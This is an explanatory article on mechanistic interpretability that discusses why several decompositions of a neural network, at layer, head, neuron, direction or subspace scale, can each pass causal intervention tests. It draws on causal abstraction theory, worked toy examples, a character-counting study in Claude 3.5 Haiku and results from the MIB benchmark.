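# Non-uniqueness of neural network decompositions: when several mediators at different scales each support a valid explanation

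## What is a mediator, and when do two decompositions really differ?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. No one writes the steps the network follows, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them by working out what its internal parts do and how they combine. They first have to choose a decomposition, which is a way of dividing the network into parts. The same network can be divided into a dozen layers, about a hundred attention heads, thousands of neurons, or an even larger number of learned directions.

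Researchers test a decomposition by intervening on one of its parts while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. Several decompositions often pass the same test. They may be compatible descriptions of the network at different scales, or they may contradict each other. Telling these cases apart requires some terms, starting with those for the parts of a network.

### Inside a transformer

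Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Each token position starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The main components of a layer are an attention block, whose attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

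Each component computes something from the current value of the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector, rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into logits. A network's activations are the values that appear anywhere in it while it processes an input, and a neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. By the middle of the network, the residual stream combines the contributions of many heads and MLPs into one vector, which can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways.

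Research on this question repeatedly uses one small task, indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the correct continuation becomes "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name higher than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average gap between their logits was 3.56. A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues matched these three steps to 26 attention heads that together form a circuit. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that reproduces the behaviour when the researcher removes or replaces the rest. They replaced the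 output of each head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no correct answer.

### Measuring what passes through a part

The term mediator comes from causal statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches that they treat with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect passes through it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators.

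Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model they used as an example gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to about 13.1. One formula covers both of the effects that matter here:

effect = (ratio after the change ÷ ratio before the change) − 1

To measure the total effect, the researcher changes the input, which here gives 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the sentence and changes only the mediator, setting it to the value it took when the sentence contained "man". Suppose, hypothetically, that doing this to one head moved the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28. The head's indirect effect would be 1, a small part of the total. Later work often applies the same logic to a difference instead of a ratio. Researchers can run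 a network twice on the same sentence with a single part altered, which is an advantage over studying patients, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug.

The choice of mediator shapes the findings in this early study. When Vig and colleagues intervened on attention heads in GPT-2 small, the effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144. When they intervened on neurons, the strongest effects came from the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different sets of sentences, and one altered attention weights while the other altered activations. But the question "where is gender bias in this model?" can't be answered without specifying the type of component.

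An indirect effect measures how much a part matters, but not what it carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To investigate the role, researchers hypothesise an explicit algorithm with named intermediate variables and test it with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its state with the value that part had on another input, the source. In the store example, the hypothesised variable might be "the name that occurs twice". Suppose the base is the sentence that repeats "John" and the source is the one that repeats "Mary". If a group of heads carries that variable, copying their state from source to base should change the network's answer from "Mary" to "John", because the algorithm's output changes in this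 way when the variable changes from "John" to "Mary".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A score of 1 means every output matched. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network does.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a toy network that computes logical AND. Its output is true only if both inputs are true, with true written as 1 and false as 0. Two hidden neurons hold the two inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, and the network adds the neurons' values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. The obvious hypothesis is that the first neuron stores the first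 input and the second neuron stores the second. We can test this by copying the first neuron's value from a source input of (1, 1) into the network's run on a base input of (0, 1). The algorithm then has two true values and outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8, or about −0.26, so it outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails on this pair. If we instead rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees and swap the first rotated coordinate, every prediction is correct.

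Each neuron allows sixteen combinations of base and source, and with these weights the network's output matches the algorithm's on fifteen of them. The wrong pair of parts therefore has an IIA of about 94 per cent. A score can be high because few of the test pairs expose a mistake, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the underlying theory does not specify which interventions a researcher should try.

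### Mediators from coarse to fine

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys the candidates, sorting interpretability research by the type of part each study manipulates. It finds that coarse parts are generally easy to search because there are few of them, but each one mixes many functions. Fine parts can isolate a single concept, but there are too many to check one by one, and finding them usually requires training an additional tool that may misrepresent the network.

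A full layer is the coarsest mediator in common use. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so even a slow method can cover them all, and a layer may be enough for a rough answer to "where should I edit this model?" But everything the network computes from the input has to pass through every layer. If the entire state after layer 6 is replaced with its value on another sentence, the output will be exactly what the network gives for that other sentence. Because such whole-state patching always transfers the other sentence's answer, researchers learn almost nothing from it about how the layer stores that answer.

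Attention heads are also easy to list, and they suit tasks like the one with Mary and John because they move information between token positions. But nearly all heads serve several functions, and one head can take over another's function. Wang and colleagues found "Backup Name Mover Heads", which copy the correct name to the output only after the researcher has disabled the heads that normally do so. A head's apparent importance may therefore depend on which other heads are disabled in the experiment.

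Neurons are the smallest units native to the network, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Grouping neurons helps when a concept is spread over several of them, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially, and 20 neurons already form more than a million. A group of whole neurons also cannot isolate a concept that occupies only a fraction of each.

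That difficulty led researchers to study directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, say 0.8 times one plus 0.6 times another, with the same weights for every input. Directions often match a recognisable concept much better than neurons do, and amplifying or suppressing one can steer a model quite precisely. But there are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Researchers don't need a hypothesis in advance to use one. Each unit the SAE learns is called a latent, and is a candidate for a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. It is hard to tell how much of the resulting list reflects the model and how much reflects the autoencoder,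 which never reproduces the activations perfectly and whose training involves chance.

Several directions together span a subspace, which can hold a variable too rich for one direction, such as whether two items are equal. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced with the toy network above, learns a rotation of the state so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the effect expected from changing a hypothesised variable. Because the researcher must supply the algorithm and suitable pairs of inputs, DAS works well for testing a hypothesis but poorly for finding one. A failed test does not show what is wrong with the hypothesis, and the survey warns that the learned part may come to contain a concept that the model lacked.

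Finally, there are non-linear units, which no fixed combination of neurons captures. Some networks encode a feature in the length of a vector, whichever way the vector points. Studying these units could reveal structure that every linear method misses, but researchers have few tools for finding them, and most causal studies so far have assumed that features are linear.

Mueller and colleagues do not name a best type of mediator. They say a good mediator explains a behaviour with few parts, across a wide range of inputs, without including unrelated behaviours, and stays faithful to the original model, but these aims conflict. They recommend directions for understanding a behaviour without a prior theory, subspaces for testing a theory, and layers, heads or neurons for locating something to edit. Even for a single goal, the evidence gives no clear ranking of methods. One study in the survey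 removed bias from a model more effectively with SAE directions than with neurons, while another found that directions from labelled examples worked much better than SAE directions. Hu and colleagues, drawing on similar evidence in neuroscience and AI, sensibly recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis to test, rather than assuming that a behaviour is organised at the level examined by the first method that worked.

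### Four kinds of difference

Two researchers can study the same behaviour in the same network and each produce a decomposition with a good score. These decompositions can differ in four ways.

The two researchers may only have relabeled the same variable. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that anyone can re-express a variable in new coordinates, adjust the functions around it to match, and obtain a formally new circuit that is just as faithful as the old one. If both researchers assign the same two-dimensional subspace to "the repeated name" but draw its axes differently, swapping the whole subspace gives the same result under both descriptions, because it moves the same information. By contrast, the 20-degree rotation in the AND network shifts information across the boundary between two variables, so the interventions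 give different results.

Or they may have worked at different scales. One can describe GPT-2 small's solution to the Mary and John task as 26 heads, as seven classes of heads, or as a three-step procedure, and these descriptions don't contradict each other. Sun and Toneva treat the level of abstraction as a choice the researcher makes by listing the variables, which can range from one for the whole network to one for each neuron. They conclude that interpretations cannot be unique as long as the level is free to vary, which amounts to saying that one can describe a thing in more or less detail.

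A difference between two decompositions is more serious when they use different parts at the same scale. For example, two researchers might both look for the variable "the repeated name" in attention heads but find it in different groups of heads. They would agree about what the network computes but disagree about where it does so. The same can happen with two subspaces of one layer.

The last possibility is a different algorithm. Take the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, while another counts and looks for duplicates. They always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps have little in common. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand for four versions of the sorting method and two of the counting method, and generated 100 variants of each. They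 then compared the networks' internal states and scored each pair of versions by how hard they were to tell apart, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Networks built from the same version scored high. The sorting versions averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting versions. So a difference of algorithm can show clearly in a network's internal states, at least when the algorithms were built in on purpose. The 0.43 also suggests that the boundaries between algorithms are not sharp, since sorting upwards and sorting downwards count as two algorithms by this measure, though many people would call them one.

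*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerates rival explanations of very small networks and defines when two explanations conflict. They are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different computational abstractions. A computational abstraction consists of an algorithm and a statement of where in the network each of its variables sits. Relabelled explanations are compatible because they share the same abstraction, and explanations at different scales are compatible because they simplify the network in different ways. Of these differences, only different parts at one scale and different algorithms can produce a conflict.

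Even then, whether two explanations conflict depends on how strong a claim each researcher makes. Strictly by the definition, explanations that place the same variable in different groups of heads are incompatible. Yet the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that a network can contain spare heads. Both researchers may be right if each claims only that their group of heads is enough to produce the behaviour, but at least one is wrong if each claims that the network ordinarily relies on their group alone.

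## How can explanations at different scales all be true of one network?

One small example is a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons compute h1 = a + b and h2 = a − b, and its output is 2·h1 − h2 = 2(a + b) − (a − b) = a + 3b. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) therefore produce 0, 1, 3 and 4. Four inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, so a researcher can work through every interchange intervention by hand.

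### Four correct accounts

The coarsest account treats the hidden layer as one variable. Swapping it is whole-state patching, so this account passes all 16 swaps.

In a finer account, h1 is "the sum", h2 is "the difference", and the predicted output is 2·sum − difference. If we run the network on the base input (1, 0) but replace h1 with its value from (1, 1), the neurons hold 2 and 1. The network then outputs 3, as predicted, even though no input produces this pair of values (a would have to be 1.5).

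The layer also contains the inputs, in the directions (h1 + h2)/2 = a and (h1 − h2)/2 = b. This account predicts an output of a + 3b. To swap b, the researcher works out both values from the neurons, replaces b and converts the result back to neuron values. If the base input is (1, 0) and b is taken from (0, 1), the neurons become 2 and 0 and the output is 4, again as predicted.

Finally, the value along the single direction 2·h1 − h2 is already the answer. Copying that value from the source, while leaving the perpendicular direction unchanged, always gives the source's output.

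Each two-variable account passes all 32 of its swaps, and each one-variable account passes all 16. Because the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, any two independent directions would also pass with suitable weights. The network therefore has infinitely many correct two-variable accounts.

Most of these accounts fit together easily. The whole layer is both variables of either pair taken together, and the single direction is a total computable from either pair. The neurons and the a/b directions are harder to reconcile because they divide the same layer into two variables in different ways. One researcher could report that the network stores its inputs separately, another that it stores their sum and difference, and both accounts would get a perfect score.

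### A non-linear output favours one account

Now suppose the output is max(0, (h1 + h2)/2) + 3·max(0, (h1 − h2)/2). The function max(0, x), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On the four inputs, (h1 + h2)/2 and (h1 − h2)/2 equal a and b, which are never negative, so the new network gives the same outputs as the old one. The two networks can give different outputs under interventions.

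| Account | Predicted output | Swaps passed, linear output | Swaps passed, non-linear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | the source's output | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sum and difference | 2·sum − difference | 32 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| a and b | a + 3b | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Single direction 2·h1 − h2 | its own value | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

One failure comes from taking (1, 0) as the base and copying the sum from (0, 0). The neurons then hold a sum of 0 and a difference of 1, so the sum/difference account predicts 2·0 − 1 = −1, but the network computes max(0, 0.5) + 3·max(0, −0.5) = 0.5. The other three failures also combine a sum of zero with a nonzero difference. Such impossible states caused no failures in the linear network, but here they make the input to one ReLU negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

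An IIA of 87.5 per cent would look respectable in a real study, but it is slightly inflated because eight of the 32 swaps pair an input with itself and cannot fail. Without them, the account passes 20 of 24 swaps, or 83 per cent.

A careless choice of inputs hides the problem. If the researcher tests only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum/difference account passes all eight swaps because both inputs have a sum of 1. Copying the sum therefore changes nothing, and a sum of zero never occurs.

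The account can also be repaired by changing its rule to max(0, (sum + difference)/2) + 3·max(0, (sum − difference)/2), after which it passes all 32 swaps again. It must pass, because this rule is the network's own formula written in terms of the sum and difference. So the ReLU gives researchers a reason to prefer the a/b directions only if they want a simple rule such as a + 3b. The interventions ruled out one combination of variables and rule, and the choice among the remaining accounts rests on a preference for simplicity. It depends even more on that preference if the alignment map can also be arbitrarily complicated, and philosophers disagree about whether the simpler of two adequate accounts is the truer one.

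### Why a summary of a correct account is also correct

The general reason why descriptions at different scales can agree comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the condition that a correct summary must meet. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. Or the researcher can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two routes must give the same result for every intervention that has a translation:

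τ(N(i)) = A(ω(i))

Here i is the intervention, N(i) is the state of the network after it, and A(ω(i)) is the state of the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. Mathematicians draw the two routes as paths around a square and say that the diagram commutes when both paths end at the same state. The diagram for the failed swap above doesn't commute, because one path ends at 0.5 and the other at −1.

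Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proved that exact summaries of this kind compose. Suppose M is a correct summary of the network N, and A is a correct summary of M. Translating from N to M and then from M to A gives

τ₂(τ₁(N(i))) = τ₂(M(ω₁(i))) = A(ω₂(ω₁(i)))

M is correct for the network N, and A is correct for M, so A is also correct for N and doesn't have to be tested on it separately. A researcher can go from neurons to groups of neurons to a short algorithm, and if every step is exact, all of these descriptions are true of the network at the same time.

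*Causal Abstraction* also divides the move from a detailed model to a coarser one into simple steps. A researcher can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable into one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the result as a model that ignores some distinctions in a causally consistent way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network with 24 hidden neurons that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. To reach the obvious algorithm, they dropped 16 of the neurons and merged the other eight into two groups of four, one for each pair of shapes. They then reduced each group's activity to "same" or "different". The resulting algorithm predicted the outcome of every swap, including all 531,441 in which the two groups took their values from different sources.

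The condition compares the results of whole runs and does not require each step of the algorithm to match a step of the network. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter version in which every mechanism of the algorithm corresponds to its own piece of the lower-level model. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

### What breaks the agreement

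A summary fails if it lumps together states that have different effects. Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it was harmful and others that it was beneficial. The total combines LDL, which makes heart disease more likely, and HDL, which protects against it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. In the two-neuron network, the sum alone fails in the same way, because it is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) although the outputs are 1 and 3.

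Agreement can also fail because of how a researcher intervenes. In the non-linear network, the single direction fails four of its 16 swaps, even though the a/b account is correct and a + 3b correctly summarizes it. The composition result still holds, because it covers only interventions that set a and b to values they can actually take. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), copying the single direction while holding the perpendicular one fixed sets a to −0.2 and b to 0.4, so the network outputs 1.2 where the account predicts 1. Copying a and b together gives exactly 1. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, reasonably ask researchers to specify which low-level changes count as a given high-level intervention.

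Rischel and Weichwald are mainly concerned with approximation, which matters here because few explanations of real networks are exact. They imagine a room with two air conditioners that both affect its temperature. A first simplification ignores one air conditioner, and a second ignores the other as well. They measure the error of each step with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with both machines at their highest setting. The steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the error between the original model and the final one is 1.52, which is more than their sum of 0.61. The original model gives a 39 per cent chance of a temperature above the lowest mark on the scale, and the final model gives 0.01 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald prove that this gap between the overall error and the sum can be as large as one likes, and they propose a different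 measure for which the overall error never exceeds the sum of the steps' errors.

IIA gives a firmer guarantee, as long as the researcher uses the same swaps throughout. If a detailed account is wrong on 5 per cent of them and a summary disagrees with that account on 5 per cent, the summary can be wrong about the network on at most 10 per cent. The guarantee disappears if each comparison uses its own test set, as might happen when different teams run them. Researchers should therefore test a coarse description of a real network directly against that network, even if it summarises a finer description that has already done well.

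### Telling nested descriptions from rivals

Some parts of a transformer are nested by design, since a block contains heads and a head contains neurons. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses this hierarchy to search for circuits at several levels at once. Descriptions based on learned directions may not nest this way, so researchers need a criterion for deciding whether one fits inside another.

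A natural test is whether each coarse variable has its own separate group of finer variables, so that setting the group sets the variable. The whole layer passes, with the two neurons as its group. The variables a and b fail because each depends on both neurons. Setting a to 0 while keeping b means giving the neurons the values b and −b, which requires first reading the network's current state.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify which changes of coordinates preserve this structure. They consider accounts that assign one concept to each group of learned coordinates. Any reversible change within a group preserves all such accounts, and so does reordering the coordinates, provided the researcher keeps track of which belong together. Every other reversible change breaks at least one account, though a particular account may still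 hold. Switching from neurons to the a/b directions mixes two single-neuron groups, so the sum/difference account does not carry over with one variable per direction.

Researchers can also look for nesting by experiment. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100 per cent. The researchers then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split into two parts, one for each word. Swapping the part for the first word had the predicted effect in 97 to 98 per cent of cases.

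They repeated the procedure on a network trained on the task with two matching or non-matching pairs. The subspace for "the first pair matches" reached an IIA of 99 per cent, but their best attempt to find the first object's identity inside it scored 51 per cent, where guessing would score 50. As far as DAS could detect, this network had kept the relation but discarded the objects' identities.

The composition result explains why BERT got a perfect score for a relation that it apparently hadn't computed yet. If a layer holds two words, and the rest of the network uses them only to decide whether one entails the other, then "entailment" is a correct summary of what the layer holds. Likewise, the single direction in the linear network passes every swap in the hidden layer, although the network doesn't compute a + 3b until the output. A coarse variable can therefore get a perfect score even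 when the layer stores only the values needed to compute it.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger example. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and can't see the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it placed line breaks correctly by the third line.

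Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in several ways. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found ten learned features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They also averaged the model's internal state at each count from 1 to 150, and found that a six-dimensional subspace captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages. In that subspace, the averages lie along a twisting curve, and the position on the curve gives the count. Finally, they identified the attention heads that produce the count. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variance in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent.

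Interventions support the subspace explanation. Removing the subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one test sentence, whose last line had reached 42 characters, the researchers changed whether the model broke the line just by replacing the contents of the subspace with the average for other character counts.

A single direction would be a simpler candidate, and it explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, but it can't explain how the model uses the count. Certain heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it nearly lines up with the other, so that they respond when the line is almost full. Numbers along a straight line can only be stretched or shifted, not rotated in this way.

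The features, the subspace and the curve nest, at least approximately. The curve lies within the subspace, and the features mark off overlapping stretches of the curve. Two or three features are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the current count falls between them. Rebuilding the curve from the ten features gives a close match with slight kinks. But the features correspond to the count only as a whole family, and they do not divide the subspace into ten separate parts. The directions of neighbouring features overlap, and those of more distant ones point partly in opposite directions, so changing one feature disturbs the readings of others.

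Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two views of the same object, and prefer the curve where they can find it. They write that features break the computation into many small pieces and impose a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it. The toy network illustrated the same point about simplicity on a smaller scale. But the curve was harder to find than the features. The team first tried to do without features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

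The output of each important first-layer head lies close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. Each feature therefore depends on several heads, which also affect other features. The two descriptions are still compatible, because the heads produce the count that the features describe. They would conflict if someone claimed that a single head was responsible for counts from 35 to 55.

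The description in terms of heads also suggested a prediction that the features alone did not. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the characters "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, but "@@" was among the few that disrupted the prediction substantially.

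## What does passing a benchmark show about a mediator?

Most of the studies described so far tested one explanation each, on inputs the researchers chose, so their scores are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores every method on the same models, tasks and interventions. In its tests, DAS located variables best, and SAE latents did no better as mediators than plain neurons. How much these results show about a mediator depends on the details of the scoring.

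### Tasks, models and paired inputs

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, researchers submit methods for finding the components and connections that a behaviour depends on. In the variable track, they submit methods for finding the part of a state that carries one variable of a hypothesised algorithm.

Both tracks use four tasks. The first is indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, and the second is adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The third is answering multiple-choice questions whose prompts contain the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The fourth is ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with an easy and a challenging part. The variable track also uses questions from RAVEL, an older benchmark, about a city's country, continent or language.

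Four of the five models are ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a six-layer transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to identify indirect objects using a circuit they had specified in advance. Only this model has a known correct circuit to compare a submitted circuit with.

Every base input comes with fixed source inputs, so researchers can't choose pairs that make their method look better. The organisers also keep a private test set. For the Mary and John task, it contains names and objects that don't appear in the public test or training data.

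### Scoring a circuit at many sizes

To test a circuit, the organisers run the model on the base input but give everything outside the circuit the values it had on the source input. For "John gave a drink to", the source might have "Bob" in place of the second "John", so that no name occurs twice. They then measure the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, and convert it into a faithfulness score:

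faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component set to its source value. Suppose the gap is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.9 for the circuit under test. The tested circuit's faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. A circuit with a gap of 4.1 would score 1.2, because it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A circuit with a gap of 0.2 would score −0.1, which is below the empty circuit's score of 0.

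A method's score should not depend on the circuit size its inventor chooses, so researchers submit either an importance score for every connection or nine circuits, which may contain from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model's connections. The organisers then plot faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. Higher is better, so CPR rewards circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and it is zero when circuits of every size behave like the full model. CMD therefore rewards circuits that match the model, including the components that work against the right answer.

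The most successful method overall was a form of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients instead of rerunning the model once per connection. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across eleven combinations of task and model, while random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. But CMD is an area, and small circuits hardly affect it. A method that found nothing useful in the top 1 per cent of connections and a perfect circuit at 2 per cent would still have a CMD of about 0.015. In a model with a million connections, 1 per cent is 10,000, far more than a person could read.

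The methods ranked differently on the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The overall winner did so 71 per cent of the time. A close variant of that method, which had some of the best CMDs on the other models, came first with 81 per cent. But a cruder form of attribution patching came second with 78 per cent, though its CMD was much worse on most of the other models. Patching every connection individually gave the best CMD for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, but here it reached only 28 per cent, below the 44 per cent for random scores. This may be partly because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. The comparison is also across different models, so it doesn't prove that faithful circuits are wrong circuits. Still, in the one model where the true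 circuit was known, a method's success at recovering it could not be reliably predicted from a good CMD on the other models.

### Scoring a located variable

A submission to the variable track specifies a layer and a token position, supplies an alignment map and its inverse, and lists the new coordinates that are supposed to carry the variable. The organisers swap those coordinates between inputs and compute the IIA. (The Mary and John task is an exception, since its score is an error in predicting the gap between logits.)

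For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question lists gray, black, white and pink as options A to D, and the answer is pink, D. The source question lists gray, black, pink and white as E, Z, F and L, and its answer is pink, F. If the researcher has found the position variable, replacing its value with the source's should make the model answer C, the third option in the base question. Replacing the letter variable's value should make it answer F. A mediator that mixes the two variables can't pass both tests.

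Mueller and colleagues compared several kinds of mediator. They used DAS to learn a subspace directly from the hypothesised algorithm. For neurons and SAE latents, they trained a mask that selected which units to swap. They also swapped the whole state. The table gives some of the scores as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole state |
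|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer letter, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer position, easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
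| Carried one in addition, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Averaged over layers, DAS beat neurons in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was the variable for the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where every method performed at chance. SAE latents averaged 1 to 14 points below neurons in all 16 comparisons that included them. At the best layer, they beat neurons in three comparisons, by one point each. On the benchmark's project page, Mueller and colleagues describe the SAE results as high-variance, sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst.

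The whole state's 100 per cent score is guaranteed, because patching the whole state at the last layer and token always transfers the source's answer. Its average score is low because patching it also transfers information that should stay where it is. A learned subspace can leave that information out, so it can score higher than the state that contains it.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten methods from four teams.

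In the circuit track, one team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods. This raised the CPR for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best all-round baseline. Another team kept only connections whose effect had the same sign across resamples of the training data, since some connections helped on certain examples and hurt on others. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, the second team's method beat the best all-round baseline on CPR (1.22 to 1.05) but did much worse on CMD (0.45 to 0.14, where lower is better).

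Only one team entered the variable track. It added non-linear functions to DAS during training, which raised the average score on Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 per cent for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 per cent for its country. The method was no better than before at finding the 1 carried in addition, where it averaged 53 per cent.

### The terms of a pass

Passing a benchmark shows that a mediator at a particular place in the network did better than the alternatives tested, for a particular hypothesised variable and a particular set of inputs and interventions. Changing any of these can change the result.

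A benchmark score depends on the type of mediator tested. At the best layer of Gemma-2, a DAS subspace scored 93 per cent for the position of the right answer, while SAE latents scored 65 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the latents might reasonably have concluded that the model had no separate variable for position. Researchers also choose the mediator's size. Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 dimensions for the answer's position and half the state's dimensions for its letter.

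The mediator's location matters just as much. Neurons carrying the answer letter in Qwen-2.5 scored 46 per cent on average over layers but 94 per cent at the best layer. For the same variable on the easy science questions with Gemma-2, DAS scored higher than neurons on average (88 to 82 per cent) but lower at the best layer (94 to 99 per cent). The search was also limited to a few hand-picked token positions for most tasks.

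The hypothesised variable and the inputs are best considered together, because poorly chosen inputs can make one variable look like another. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, where the units add up to 11 and a one carries over to the tens. The source is 21 + 60 = 81, which has the same tens digits but nothing to carry. If we copy "no carry" from the source into the base, the algorithm predicts 81. Copying the tens digit of the source's answer, 8, would also give 81. On pairs like this, a mediator for the tens digit gets a perfect score when tested as a mediator for the carry.

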